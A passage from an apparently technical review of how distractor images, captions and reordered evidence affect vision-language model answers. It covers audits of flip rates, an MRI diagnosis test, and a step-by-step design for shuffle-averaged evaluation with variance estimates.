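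L = L(correct answer) + (λ / 4) × Σₙ KL(p₀ ‖ pₙ), with n = 1, 2, 4, 8.

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. It covers all the options, so it also penalises a shift from one wrong answer to another. The method treats p₀ as fixed during each update. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its single-image answers worse.

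The researchers trained a small add-on with 12,708 questions, none of them from the five test datasets. The table gives circular accuracy in percent, averaged over those five datasets.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No distractors | One | Five | Loss from none to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.7 | 64.9 | 51.4 | 19.3 |
| Trained with distractors | 72.0 | 69.0 | 64.1 | 7.9 |
| Same, with mask between images | 72.8 | 70.8 | 63.0 | 9.8 |
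| Same, with consistency term (λ = 1) | 74.8 | 71.7 | 67.0 | 7.8 |

With five distractors, consistency training raised circular accuracy by 16 points, but ordinary training on the same prompts raised it by 13. The consistency term added about 3 points at every number of distractors, including none, so it improved the model overall but hardly changed how much distractors lowered its accuracy. Attention shifted from the distractors to the gold image after both kinds of training, and Huynh and colleagues also attribute this shift to the training data rather than the consistency term.

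The gain also varied widely across datasets. With five distractors, circular accuracy rose by 43 points on CLEVR and 21 on What'sUp, but by only 2 to 8 on the other three. Some of the CLEVR gain may have little to do with distraction. With the gold image alone, the untrained model had a mean accuracy of 87.7 percent on CLEVR but a circular accuracy of only 70.7, so its answers often depended on the order of the options. Training raised the single-image circular score to 86.7. Mean accuracy for the trained models, or a comparison with a model trained on the same questions without distractors, would help separate this improvement from better resistance to distractors.

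When the prompt named the gold image, training raised circular accuracy by 16.7 points with five distractors. Huynh and colleagues take this as evidence that training reduces interference and not just selection errors. But with only one distractor, training still raised accuracy by 16.1 points under the naming prompt, compared with 6.8 under the ordinary prompt. Much of the gain may therefore come from better handling of the awkward naming prompt.

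The method is promising because it adds no work when the model answers questions. However, it has not been tried on another model. The researchers also drew the test distractors at random, so the method's effect on hard distractors from a retriever is unknown.

### Captions and details inside the image

Irrelevant material can also be text. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that either an image or a caption answers, but not both. They took the questions that a model answered correctly from the useful source alone, added the other source, and counted how many answers became wrong. On their main set, across seven open models, adding the caption made 3.4 to 13.6 percent of the image-based answers wrong, while adding the image did so for at most 0.5 percent of the caption-based answers.

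That difference is due in large part to the easy text questions, at least 99 percent of which the models answered correctly without the image. On a harder set, captions hurt accuracy more than images did for only two of the seven models. Images hurt it more for four, and the result for InternVL3 was unclear. Zhou and colleagues found that a model tends to abandon a source more easily if it uses that source less accurately than the other.

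They also ran a text version of the black-image control. On average, true captions changed 7.8 percent of visual answers from right to wrong, and meaningless filler of the same length changed 3.6 percent. These rates don't count wrong answers that a caption corrected. For LLaVA-1.5, captions made 128 right answers wrong and corrected 107 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by only one point. Telling models that the caption might be irrelevant did not help, and naming the gold image had mixed results.

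Newer proprietary models are also affected. On a set of only 63 visual questions, with captions written to mislead the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash abandoned 9.1 percent of its correct visual answers (five answers) and Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 11.7 percent (seven answers), compared with an average of 27.4 percent for the open models.

A distractor can also be part of the gold image. To build Distract-Bench, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, 2026) used an image generator to add true but irrelevant details to 506 pictures, and people checked that the answers stayed the same. Ten models lost 1.2 to 12.8 points; GPT-5 lost 3.6. Each question has only one image, so choosing the wrong image cannot explain the losses.

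All six open models trained to reason at length lost more points than the models they were built from, though five of the six share one base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That model lost 6.3 points, and its five reasoning versions lost 8.1 to 12.8. Wrong answers also mentioned the added detail more often than correct ones did. For GPT-5, the rates were 53 percent and 9 percent. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning can lead a model to treat an irrelevant detail as evidence.

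In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) placed one to four distractors inside each image. Accuracy fell, but the models did not reason for longer. Irrelevant sentences in the question also lowered accuracy, and these did lengthen the models' reasoning. In object recognition, objects associated with a different answer, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle, lowered accuracy most. In geometry problems, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy fell most when the distractors were tables of data, which have little in common with a geometric figure.

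## An audit of 18 models under reordering

Huynh and colleagues tested each question with its images in only one order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, June 2026) reports an audit, Facet-Probe, that used several. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, rearranging the same material between runs, and counted the questions that received more than one answer. Every model changed some of its answers. But a model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same, and the researchers' main check for this covered only two of the 18 models.

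### What the audit reordered

The models were six proprietary ones, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5, and 12 open ones. The researchers took 70 to 200 questions from each of 12 datasets and reordered five kinds of material:

- the options of a multiple-choice question
- short passages of evidence
- whole documents in a ranked list
- sets of images
- mixed sequences of text, images and tables

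Three of the five averages in the main results measure how vision-language models read text without images. The document results come from HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, the passage results from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and the option results from MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, all of which are text-only. Only the image sets and mixed sequences contain images.

The image sets came from MedFrameQA, which has two to five medical images per question, and Mantis-Eval, which has three to six. The mixed sequences came from recipes with three to six components, financial documents with 13 to 17, and MultiModalQA, a set of short factual questions with captions, images and tables.

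Every model received each question with its evidence in the same six random orders. A question with two images has only two possible orders, so the researchers reused both. They did not check that the evidence contained the answer, since a real retriever may miss it. The audit compares complete orders, so it cannot show whether a model does better with the gold item first or last.

### Why more orders reveal more changes

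Paruchuri and colleagues report the flip rate, which counts a question if any of its six answers differs from the others. Trying more orders can therefore only raise it. Suppose that each order independently has a probability p of producing a second answer instead of the usual one. The chance that m orders reveal both answers is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ − pᵐ.

If p is 10 percent, a change appears 18 percent of the time with two orders, 27 percent with three, 47 percent with six and 92 percent with 24, even though the model is equally unstable in all four cases. Extra orders make the shuffle average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it.

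*Maya a1* (2026) measured the same effect by reordering the options given to a decision model. Among five-option questions whose answer changed at least once across five orders, testing two random orders detected the change in 56 percent, and testing four detected it in 92 percent. With 12 options and six orders, the figures were 48 and 82 percent. Flip rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of orders. Even then, Facet-Probe's six runs include fewer distinct orders for a pair of images than for a long financial document.

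A high flip rate also doesn't mean that accuracy depends much on order. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked open models multiple-choice questions about videos with the options in ten orders. Overall, 54 percent of the answers changed at least once, but no model's score on any of the three benchmarks moved by more than 5.8 points, because changes from right to wrong mostly cancelled changes from wrong to right.

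### How often answers changed

The table gives flip rates in percent for eight of the models and the average over all 18. The last column also covers reordering the text passages and answer options.

| Model | Text documents | Image sets | Mixed sequences | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
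| ChatGPT 5.5 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
| MedGemma 27B | 25 | 19 | 51 | 37 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 37 | 25 | 60 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| Average of 18 models | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most stable model, with a mean of 13.4 percent. By the paper's definition, this is a share of questions, averaged over the five kinds of reordering, although the paper calls it a share of trials. The chance of an unusual answer in a typical trial is much lower.

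Mixed sequences had about twice the flip rate of image sets, but this doesn't show that mixing text and images makes models less stable. The questions were different, and many of the mixed prompts had more components, so they had more possible orders. The answers were also harder to compare, because the model often wrote a paragraph instead of choosing an option as it did for image sets, and Gemini Pro judged whether the six paragraphs meant the same thing.

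Flip rates depended heavily on how answers were compared. Between 81 and 99 percent of the mixed answers changed in exact wording, mostly because of paraphrasing. A second judge, ChatGPT 5.4-mini, agreed with the first moderately well on Claude's answers and better on the others. On 181 MultiModalQA questions with short answers, the judge gave the Gemini models flip rates 4.8 to 11.1 points higher than a direct check of whether each answer was correct. Some of that gap is legitimate, because a change from one wrong answer to another counts as a flip in meaning but not in correctness.

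Moving an image relative to the text may matter more than moving it among other images. *Where the Image Sits* tested seven small open models with the image at four places in the prompt. Moving the image from the beginning to just before the question changed only 4 percent of answers and left accuracy the same, while moving it to the end lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and also found that the order of image and text affected answers. Facet-Probe shuffled all the components at once, so it can't separate this effect from the effects of reordering the passages or the images.

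### Repeating the same order

Paruchuri and colleagues ran some prompts six times in their original order to estimate how many answers would change without reordering. They then subtracted this flip rate from the flip rate across six different orders.

On the MedFrameQA image sets, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer to 3 percent of questions when the order stayed the same and 10 percent when it varied. Gemini 3 Flash changed 10 percent and 14 percent. Reordering therefore added about 7 points for Pro, or about 14 of the 195 questions, and 4 points for Flash, or about eight questions. Flash's difference is small enough that it could easily be chance.

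The researchers report no same-order flip rate for the mixed sequences, where half of the answers changed and this control would matter most. For text documents, reordering added only 2.2 percentage points to the flip rate for Flash and 2.4 for Pro, according to an appendix. The total flip rates in the main results are 13 and 8 percent. If these figures cover comparable questions, order did not cause most of the changed answers on documents.

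The two Gemini models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output at each step. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, which add randomness, repeating the same order changed nearly as many MedFrameQA answers as reordering did. The Claude and ChatGPT models did not accept a temperature setting, so their flip rates include an unknown amount of randomness. In a separate check with three identical calls, the answers differed in 6 percent of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29 percent for ChatGPT 5.5. But taking the majority answer from three calls for each order changed the flip rates by no more than 4 points, which suggests that order has an effect beyond this randomness.

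Open models running on the researcher's own computer are easier to control. Zhu and colleagues took the most common answer over ten option orders, then repeated the whole procedure. The answer changed for 0 to 3.7 percent of questions, depending on the model, because of tiny rounding errors. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu tested whether rounding could also explain order sensitivity by running the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B at higher numerical precision. The model gave the same answer in all 24 option orders for 48 percent of questions, compared with 49 percent at ordinary precision, so rounding was clearly not the main cause of its order sensitivity.

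### Questions that name a position

Some benchmarks that Tian and colleagues shuffled may have contained questions whose correct answer depends on image order. To avoid this, Paruchuri and colleagues removed every image-set question whose wording or answer options mention an image's position. This left 18 of the 70 Mantis-Eval questions and 195 of the 200 MedFrameQA questions, so the remaining results depend mainly on medical images.

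The researchers had already run some analyses on the unscreened questions, and one of these shows how much the screen matters. It compared voting over repeated runs in the original order with voting over runs in different orders. On the image sets, most of which were from Mantis-Eval, voting in the original order scored about 40 points higher. A real order effect of that size is implausible for these models, and it is more likely that shuffling made the answer key wrong.

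The screen can still miss questions that depend on order without naming a position, such as one about how a wound healed over several photographs. A person would have to read each question to catch these.

The remaining Mantis-Eval questions may also have too much influence. According to the paper, each average weights its datasets equally, so 18 questions would count as much as 195. But the image-set averages for both Gemini models match their MedFrameQA rates, so the effect may be small for them.

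### A statistical model of order noise

The researchers also tried to separate random order effects from consistent ones. They adapted item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. In the audit, the models are the students. The log-odds of a given outcome are

αᵢ × (ability of the model − difficulty of question i − order bias − order noise),

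where αᵢ measures how sharply question i distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The order bias is a shift that all questions in a dataset share on, for example, the third of their six runs. The order noise is a separate random shift for each question in each order, and the main estimate is how widely these shifts vary. To focus on stability, the researchers defined the outcome as whether an answer matches the model's most common answer to that question.

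The estimated noise was 0.10 for text documents, 0.15 for image sets and 0.27 for mixed sequences. The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so the ranking is tentative. The effects are also small. A shift of 0.15 would raise a 50 percent chance to about 54 percent.

The noise term is the same for all 18 models, so if one order confuses Claude and helps Gemini, the two effects largely cancel out. The estimate can therefore be small even with flip rates of 24 to 50 percent. The bias term can't detect a preference for the first or last slot because the third run of one question uses a different random order from the third run of another. For most purposes, the flip rate and its same-order control are easier to interpret and more useful.

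### Capability and newer models

Models with higher estimated ability changed their answers less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across the 18 models. Li and colleagues saw the same tendency in text-only tests. Part of it is arithmetic. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, point out that a question whose answer changes must have at least one wrong answer among its runs. With m runs per question, therefore,

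flip rate ≤ m × (1 − accuracy).

A model that is 95 percent accurate over six runs can change its answer to at most 30 percent of questions, but this limit doesn't fully explain why more accurate models change their answers less often. When Ok and colleagues reordered answer options for 41 open text models, they also found a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and how often answers changed, and it persisted where the limit had no effect. Answers changed most often when a model's two leading options were close in probability, which suggests that order mainly affects decisions that are already uncertain.

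The relationship is weaker for image sets. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, changed 19 percent of its answers on these sets, fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (21 percent) and ChatGPT 5.4-mini (31 percent). Its lower flip rate does not show that it interprets images more accurately, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in every order has a flip rate of zero.

The audit used the models as companies served them between 4 and 25 May 2026, and newer models have since appeared. Several later papers tested models no newer than these. Lee and colleagues, for example, included GPT-5.4 in their test of conflicting evidence, where it strongly favoured the image when the text came first but followed the image and text about equally when the image came first.

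Ok and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer models. Reordering the answer options changed proprietary models' answers about as often as repeating the same order did, except for gpt-6-luna, whose answers changed clearly more often under reordering. The test covered multiple-choice text questions, so it doesn't show whether newer models are equally stable when images or retrieved documents are reordered.

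### Rewriting the evidence first

If order is irrelevant, one remedy is to make the model put the evidence into a standard form before answering. Paruchuri and colleagues call this canonicalizing and tested it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Questions | What changed order | Pro, before and after | Flash, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA (medical text) | Evidence passages | 30 → 18 | 26 → 30 |
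| MathVision (mathematics with images) | Answer options | 29 → 29 | 35 → 35 |

Canonicalizing lowered Pro's flip rate on the medical text by 12 points but slightly raised Flash's. Each result comes from only 50 or 100 questions, so even Pro's improvement is uncertain. When the model also reconciled several passes, the flip rate went back up to 29 percent for Pro and rose to 40 percent for Flash.

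The researchers conclude that canonicalizing the order helps with text but not with vision. The comparison cannot support this, because the MathVision test reordered the answer options but not the images. Canonicalizing also did almost nothing for text questions with reordered options, so it may help with reordered evidence but not reordered options. A fair test would canonicalize a set of shuffled images.

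A larger reasoning budget lowered Pro's flip rate on the same medical questions, from 41 percent with about 1,000 tokens to 28 percent with 24,000. It made no difference on the easier MMLU-Pro questions, where the rate was already about 11 percent. Adding a short note about order to the prompt raised the flip rate by an average of 2 points across five models.

### Voting and abstaining

A system can also run the model several times and combine the answers. The next table shows the accuracy of such methods with the two Gemini models, averaged over 26 combinations of model, dataset and kind of reordering.

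| Method | Runs | Accuracy | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 62.9% | All |
| Answer only if two runs agree | 2 | 64.8% of those answered | 79.7% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 64.8% | All |
| Majority of six | 6 | 64.0% | All |
| Always the worst order | 6 | 58.0% | All |
| Always the best order | 6 | 67.4% | All |

The last two rows require knowing the correct answers, so they only give bounds. A perfect choice among the six orders would add only 4.5 points, and voting over three orders recovers 1.9 of them. Voting over six did slightly worse than voting over three, perhaps because of ties or chance.

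Abstaining and three-way voting seem to gain the same 1.9 points, and Paruchuri and colleagues favour abstaining because it needs one run fewer. But abstaining achieves its score by leaving out a fifth of the questions, while voting achieves the same score on all of them. The researchers acknowledge this and state that accuracy would be about 59 percent if abstentions counted as wrong. Their own figures point to a lower number:

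0.648 × 0.797 = 0.52.

Averages over 26 combinations need not multiply exactly, but the system could reach 59 percent only by answering far more questions in the combinations where it was most accurate. If 52 percent is about right, a single run would have answered roughly half of the withheld questions correctly. Abstaining is then worthwhile only if a person or a better model can handle the withheld questions, or if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

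Disagreement between runs identifies harder questions. In *Maya a1*, the original model was 41.6 percent accurate on the questions whose answers changed and 78.6 percent accurate on the rest. But comparing only two runs misses many unstable answers. In Facet-Probe's text tests, it detected 47 to 80 percent of the questions whose answers changed across six orders. The image set, Mantis-Eval, had too few clean questions to measure this reliably.

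Answers that are likely to change under reordering can be identified with less computation than a second run. Zhu and colleagues used the gap in probability between a model's two leading options, which requires access to the model's probabilities. Among the fifth of questions with the smallest gaps, 90 percent of answers changed, compared with 49 percent of the others. Asking the model how confident it is worked badly. For all seven models that Paruchuri and colleagues tested this way, answers changed more often than the stated confidence implied, by 9 to 62 points.

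Combining a system's answers from different orders can also make them stable without making them correct. Ok and colleagues multiplied each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reverse order, which removed about a third of the answer changes. Some of the newly stable answers were wrong in every order.

Cheng and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on order from the model itself. Their method gives every image in a set the same starting position and stops the images from attending to one another, so the model has almost no information about their order. For tasks that swap an image with the question, it lets the two attend to each other. Applied without retraining, the method made answers more consistent in all 24 combinations of model and test, but lowered average accuracy in 18. Tian and colleagues had also found that isolating images reduced accuracy.

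To recover the lost accuracy, Cheng and colleagues trained the attention layers to reproduce the original model's answer probabilities. For each of three small open models, the average share of questions answered correctly in every order was then similar to or higher than with majority voting. The method needs only one run per question. The image-order tests used only two images at a time, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a long list of retrieved photographs.

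### Reordering a brain scan

When a model reads medical scans, a changed answer can mean a different diagnosis. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) used MRI scans of 90 patients, half with glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half with a tumour that had spread to the brain from elsewhere. Laboratory tests had confirmed every diagnosis.

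Each scan is a series of images, typically about 20 slices through the head. Four models had to name the type of tumour or answer "unsure", first with the slices in their natural order, then reversed, then in three random orders. The table shows the percentage of diagnoses that differed from the one given in natural order. T1 scans used a contrast agent, and T2 scans did not depend on one.

| Model | Scan | Accuracy, natural order | Changed when reversed | Changed in each of three shuffles |
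|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T1 | 80.0 | 11.1 | 3.3 / 14.4 / 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T2 | 63.3 | 21.1 | 16.7 / 22.2 / 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | T1 | 72.2 | 5.6 | 11.1 / 8.9 / 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | T2 | 52.2 | 14.4 | 11.1 / 11.1 / 14.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T1 | 60.0 | 7.8 | 11.1 / 13.3 / 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T2 | 45.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 / 21.1 / 17.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | T1 | 63.6 | 23.9 | 19.3 / 21.6 / 19.3 |
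| MedGemma-27B | T2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 57.8 / 51.1 / 48.9 |

Results from a single shuffle can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 3.3 percent of its T1 diagnoses in the first shuffle, which the paper's main results use, and 14.4 percent in the second. Khoramfar and colleagues call the highest rate across the three shuffles the worst case, but the share of patients whose diagnosis changed in at least one shuffle could be higher. For Gemini on T1 scans, that share could be from 14.4 percent, if the second shuffle affected every patient the others did, to 26.5 percent, if each shuffle affected different patients.

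Reversing the slices is a fairer test of irrelevant order than shuffling them, because neighbouring slices stay together. Shuffling separates them, which might make the scan harder for a radiologist to read too. The researchers describe shuffling as a stress test. They report no repeated runs in the same order, so some of the smaller rates could reflect ordinary randomness, even at temperature 0.

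Some of the changes were improvements. The first shuffle altered ten of GPT-5.4's T2 diagnoses; nine became correct and one became wrong, which raised its accuracy from 52 to about 61 percent. In the same shuffle, MedGemma lost 18 of its 43 correct T2 diagnoses. A flip rate counts both results as instability, so readers also need the accuracy figures to tell whether reordering did harm.

In another test, the researchers moved the slices showing the tumour to the beginning or the end. Moving them to the end changed fewer diagnoses than moving them to the beginning in six of the eight combinations of model and scan. This doesn't establish a recency effect, because the test measures agreement with the original diagnosis, which may have been wrong.

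They also removed all the tumour slices, leaving only distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro still named a tumour type for 59 percent of the T1 scans and MedGemma for 76 percent. A neuroradiologist who examined 30 of the reduced scans without knowing the diagnoses answered "unsure" every time.

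## How to build a shuffle-averaged noise test

Each experiment so far measured only part of what the designer of a retrieval system needs to know. Liu and colleagues moved the gold passage but tested only three slots, while *Same Evidence, Different Answer* compared complete orders without tracking where the gold item was. A single test can measure the effects of both gold position and overall order. It adds irrelevant items in steps, averages accuracy over orders, and keeps a separate result for each gold slot. The procedure below works for passages or images if each question has exactly one gold item.

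### Choosing questions and checking the evidence

The test needs questions that models usually get wrong without evidence and right with the gold item alone. To find them, the experimenter runs every candidate question under both conditions, preferably on a model not used in the test.

Using the tested model to screen questions creates a bias. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 60 percent of equivalent prompts. If one correct answer with the gold item is enough to keep the question, the model will still fail it in 40 percent of later equivalent prompts, and those failures will look like harm from distractors. All the models in a comparison should also receive the same questions, even if screening each model separately would have selected different ones.

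Screening and sampling can leave an unrepresentative set of questions. Liu and colleagues compared their samples of about 500 questions with the full datasets on features such as the number of useful passages, and accepted differences of up to 5 percentage points.

The next step is to check that the gold item contains the answer and that no distractor does. A string search catches many errors, but a person has to check short answers such as "two", which appear in many passages by chance. The experimenter also has to remove questions that name a position, such as "the first image", because shuffling changes their answers. If the experimenter inserts a gold item that the retriever missed, labeling that question makes it possible to repeat the analysis without it.

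Each distractor then needs a hardness score. The distracting effect can serve as this score if the prompt includes the question's photograph. Hard and weak distractors should have similar lengths so that hardness does not vary with prompt length.

Few questions have enough hard distractors to fill a long prompt, and the results of Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that many have none even among a strong retriever's top ten passages. A practical design therefore compares a set of weak distractors with the same set after one is replaced by a hard distractor.

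### Nested distractor sets

If the distractors for each prompt size are drawn separately, a drop in accuracy between five items and ten could come from the larger number or from distractors that happen to be harder. Nested sets avoid this problem. The experimenter lists the distractors for each question once and fills every prompt from the top of that list. The prompt with three items has the first two distractors, the one with five has the first four, and the one with ten has all nine.

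The list should be in random order. Liu and colleagues filled their prompts from the top of the retriever's ranking. This also gives nested sets, but the distractors added at larger k rank lower and so tend to be less distracting. They may do less harm than the earlier ones, and that alone may flatten the curve.

A second random order should determine where the chosen distractors go in the prompt. If one list determined both selection and position, each new distractor would go at the end, and the effect of adding distractors would be mixed with the effect of placing them late. One layout per question works for every prompt size, because deleting items from a random order of nine leaves the rest in random order.

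### Why raising the retriever's top-k is a different experiment

Engineers often vary k by passing more of the retriever's list to the reader. The extra passages may include the first gold item, a second gold item, or only distractors, so a larger k can change the amount of relevant evidence as well as the amount of noise.

In Liu and colleagues' InfoSeek sample of 496 questions, increasing the number of passages from ten to 50 would supply the missing evidence for 100 questions and could give others a second gold passage.

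As a rough example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 148 of the 496 questions correctly when given the retriever's ordinary list of ten passages. The list included a gold passage for 254 questions, and the model answered 121 of those correctly (47.6 percent). If both figures come from the same prompts, it got about 27 of the other 242 right (11 percent).

Now suppose that using 20 passages instead of ten supplies the gold passage for another 10 percent of questions. Assume that accuracy is 26 percent on those questions, because their gold passage comes late in the prompt, and that it falls by 2 points where the gold passage was already present and stays at 11 percent where it is still missing. Overall accuracy would then rise from 29.7 to 30.1 percent, even though the extra distractors made the reader worse.

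A top-k curve can therefore stay flat even when distractors do considerable harm. The nested test isolates that harm because it includes the gold item at every k. Top-k curves are still useful for choosing how many passages a particular system should pass on.

### Random shuffles or balanced rotation

Random shuffles are the simplest way to estimate the shuffle average, and any number of them gives an unbiased result. They cover the slots unevenly, however. With k = 10, the chance that six random orders never put the gold item in slot 0 is

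0.9⁶ = 0.53.

For 53 percent of questions, the test would have no result for the slot that mattered most in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Only 20 percent of questions, about 100 of 500, would have results for both the first and last slots and could be used to compare the two slots on the same question.

Balanced rotation guarantees that each item occupies each position once. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the options of multiple-choice questions. Each new prompt moves every option along by one position, so K options need K prompts. Testing every possible order of five options would take 120 prompts instead of five. The researchers also prove that averaging over the rotations cancels position bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability, whichever option is there.

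Rotating a whole list puts every item in every position but barely changes its neighbours, a drawback that the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) points out for answer options. In a rotation of ten passages, the same distractor comes directly before the gold item in nine of the ten prompts. If that distractor is especially misleading, the average will depend on it.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) adds rotations of the reversed list, so five options need ten prompts. Reversing the list swaps which of two neighbours comes first but keeps the same items next to each other.

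For a test with one gold item, a better method is to shuffle the distractors once per question and insert the gold item in each slot in turn. The gold item then has different neighbours in every prompt, while no distractor moves by more than one place between consecutive prompts. This extends the gold-position protocol to every slot. Because the distractor order is random, the average over slots is an unbiased estimate of the shuffle average.

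If ten prompts per question are too many, the experimenter can test slots 0 and 9 for every question and rotate the other eight slots among questions, four at a time. With 500 questions, slots 0 and 9 would each have 500 results and the others 250 each. The shuffle average must be the mean of the ten slot accuracies, because a plain average of all the answers would give slots 0 and 9 twice the weight of any other slot.

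Inserting the gold item in every slot varies its position but leaves the distractors in the same relative order. A flip rate that covers both kinds of change also needs some fully random orders. Six per question would match the number in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*.

### The procedure in pseudocode

The following version uses up to nine distractors and two levels of hardness.

```
fix the questions, comparisons and random seed in advance

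for each question:
    entry  = random order of its 9 weak distractors   # which join first
    layout = second random order of the same items    # where they stand

    for hardness in [all weak, one hard]:
        if hardness is one hard:
            swap entry[0] for the hard distractor in both lists
        for k in [3, 5, 10]:
            chosen = first k - 1 items of entry, arranged as in layout
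            for slot in 0 to k - 1:
                save chosen with the gold item inserted at slot

add the controls
run every model on the same saved prompts

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw whole questions with replacement
    recompute every average and difference
report the middle 95 percent of each result
```

This gives 36 prompts per question, or 18,000 for 500 questions, not counting the controls. Adding k = 20 with every slot would raise the total to 38,000. Small open models make this affordable. Liu and colleagues spent about $5 on computing to test four combinations of reader and benchmark with up to 20 passages.

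Saving the prompts before running any model prevents the experimenter from choosing favourable orders later, and lets every model be tested on the same orders. Liu and colleagues wrote down their decision rules before most of their experiments, and checked by computer that each question had the same distractors in all three gold positions.

The software version should stay the same throughout the test. When Liu and colleagues upgraded one library, 3.4 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers in their main experiment changed, even though the model always chose the most probable next token.

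### Controls

The controls use the same questions and include prompts with no evidence, with only the gold item, with only distractors, and with black images or meaningless text of the same length in place of the distractors.

For the same-order control, one saved prompt needs to be run as many times as there are orders in the flip-rate calculation. That prompt should use one of the saved random orders, because the retriever's own order may be unusually easy or hard.

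The test should use the same temperature as the finished system, even if a temperature of zero would make repeated runs agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature merely to reduce noise, because this can also change the average score. In one of the paper's examples, the change raises the expected score from 67 to 75 percent.

### More questions or more orders?

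The shuffle average is uncertain for two reasons. Another sample of questions might be easier or harder, and another set of random orders might suit the reader better or worse. Let B be the variance between questions in their accuracy averaged over orders, and W the average variance between orders of the same question. With n questions and m random orders of each,

standard error = √[(B + W/m) / n].

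Miller derives this formula for repeated answers to the same prompt, and it also applies to random orders. Adding orders shrinks only the second term, while adding questions shrinks both.

Suppose B = 0.15 and W = 0.08. These assumed values are plausible because their sum is the variance of right-or-wrong scores at about 36 percent accuracy.

| Questions | Orders per question | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
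|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.14 |
| 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 1.81 |
| 500 | Unlimited | – | 1.73 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.88 |

Averaging each question over six orders reduces the standard error by 16 percent, and using more orders can't reduce it by more than 19 percent in total. Using the same number of prompts, 3,000, to test new questions instead reduces it by 59 percent.

The balance depends on the ratio of W to B. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For the median model, the variance between runs was only about a third of the variance between problems, because most problems were passed every time or failed every time. In Miller's hypothetical example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between runs is twice the variance between problems. Neither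 ratio was calculated for shuffling, so the experimenter should estimate it in a pilot with two or three random orders per question.

If pᵢ is the share of m orders in which the reader answers question i correctly, the estimates are

W = average of [m / (m − 1)] × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

B = variance of pᵢ between questions − W/m.

W includes both the reader's ordinary randomness and the effect of order. The same-order control gives the ordinary randomness, and subtracting that from W gives the part due to order. These formulas assume independent random orders, so they don't apply exactly to balanced rotation.

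Verified questions also cost more than extra prompts. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, the best number of runs per question is

√[(W/B) × (cost of preparing a question / cost of one model call)].

With the variances assumed above, six orders are best when preparing a question costs as much as about 67 model calls. Paying a person to check a gold passage and nine distractors could easily cost more than that, at least compared with calls to a small open model. Using ten slots per question can then be reasonable even though it adds little precision to the average, and a complete slot curve requires all ten.

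The test can run some questions more times than others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats only selected tasks and uses the disagreement between their runs to bound the error. On a programming benchmark with a budget of 1,100 outputs, this method gave narrower intervals than random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31 percent.

### Comparing two readers

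Extra orders help more when comparing two readers. If both answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, because a blurred photograph is likely to lower both readers' accuracy. The noise from orders and repeated runs cancels less, so it makes up a larger share of the noise that remains.

Suppose two readers both have the variances assumed above, their average scores on individual questions correlate at 0.8, and their order noise is independent. With 500 questions, using six orders instead of one cuts the standard error of the difference between them from 2.1 points to 1.3. That is a 37 percent reduction, compared with 16 percent for a single reader's average. Using the same orders for both readers may reduce the error further, since some orders are probably hard for both.

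Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern for repeated runs across many benchmarks. In comparisons on shared questions, generating different answers usually added more noise than sampling questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference had to be about 11 points to be significant with one run and no pairing. Pairing the questions and averaging over runs lowered this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

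### A paired bootstrap over questions

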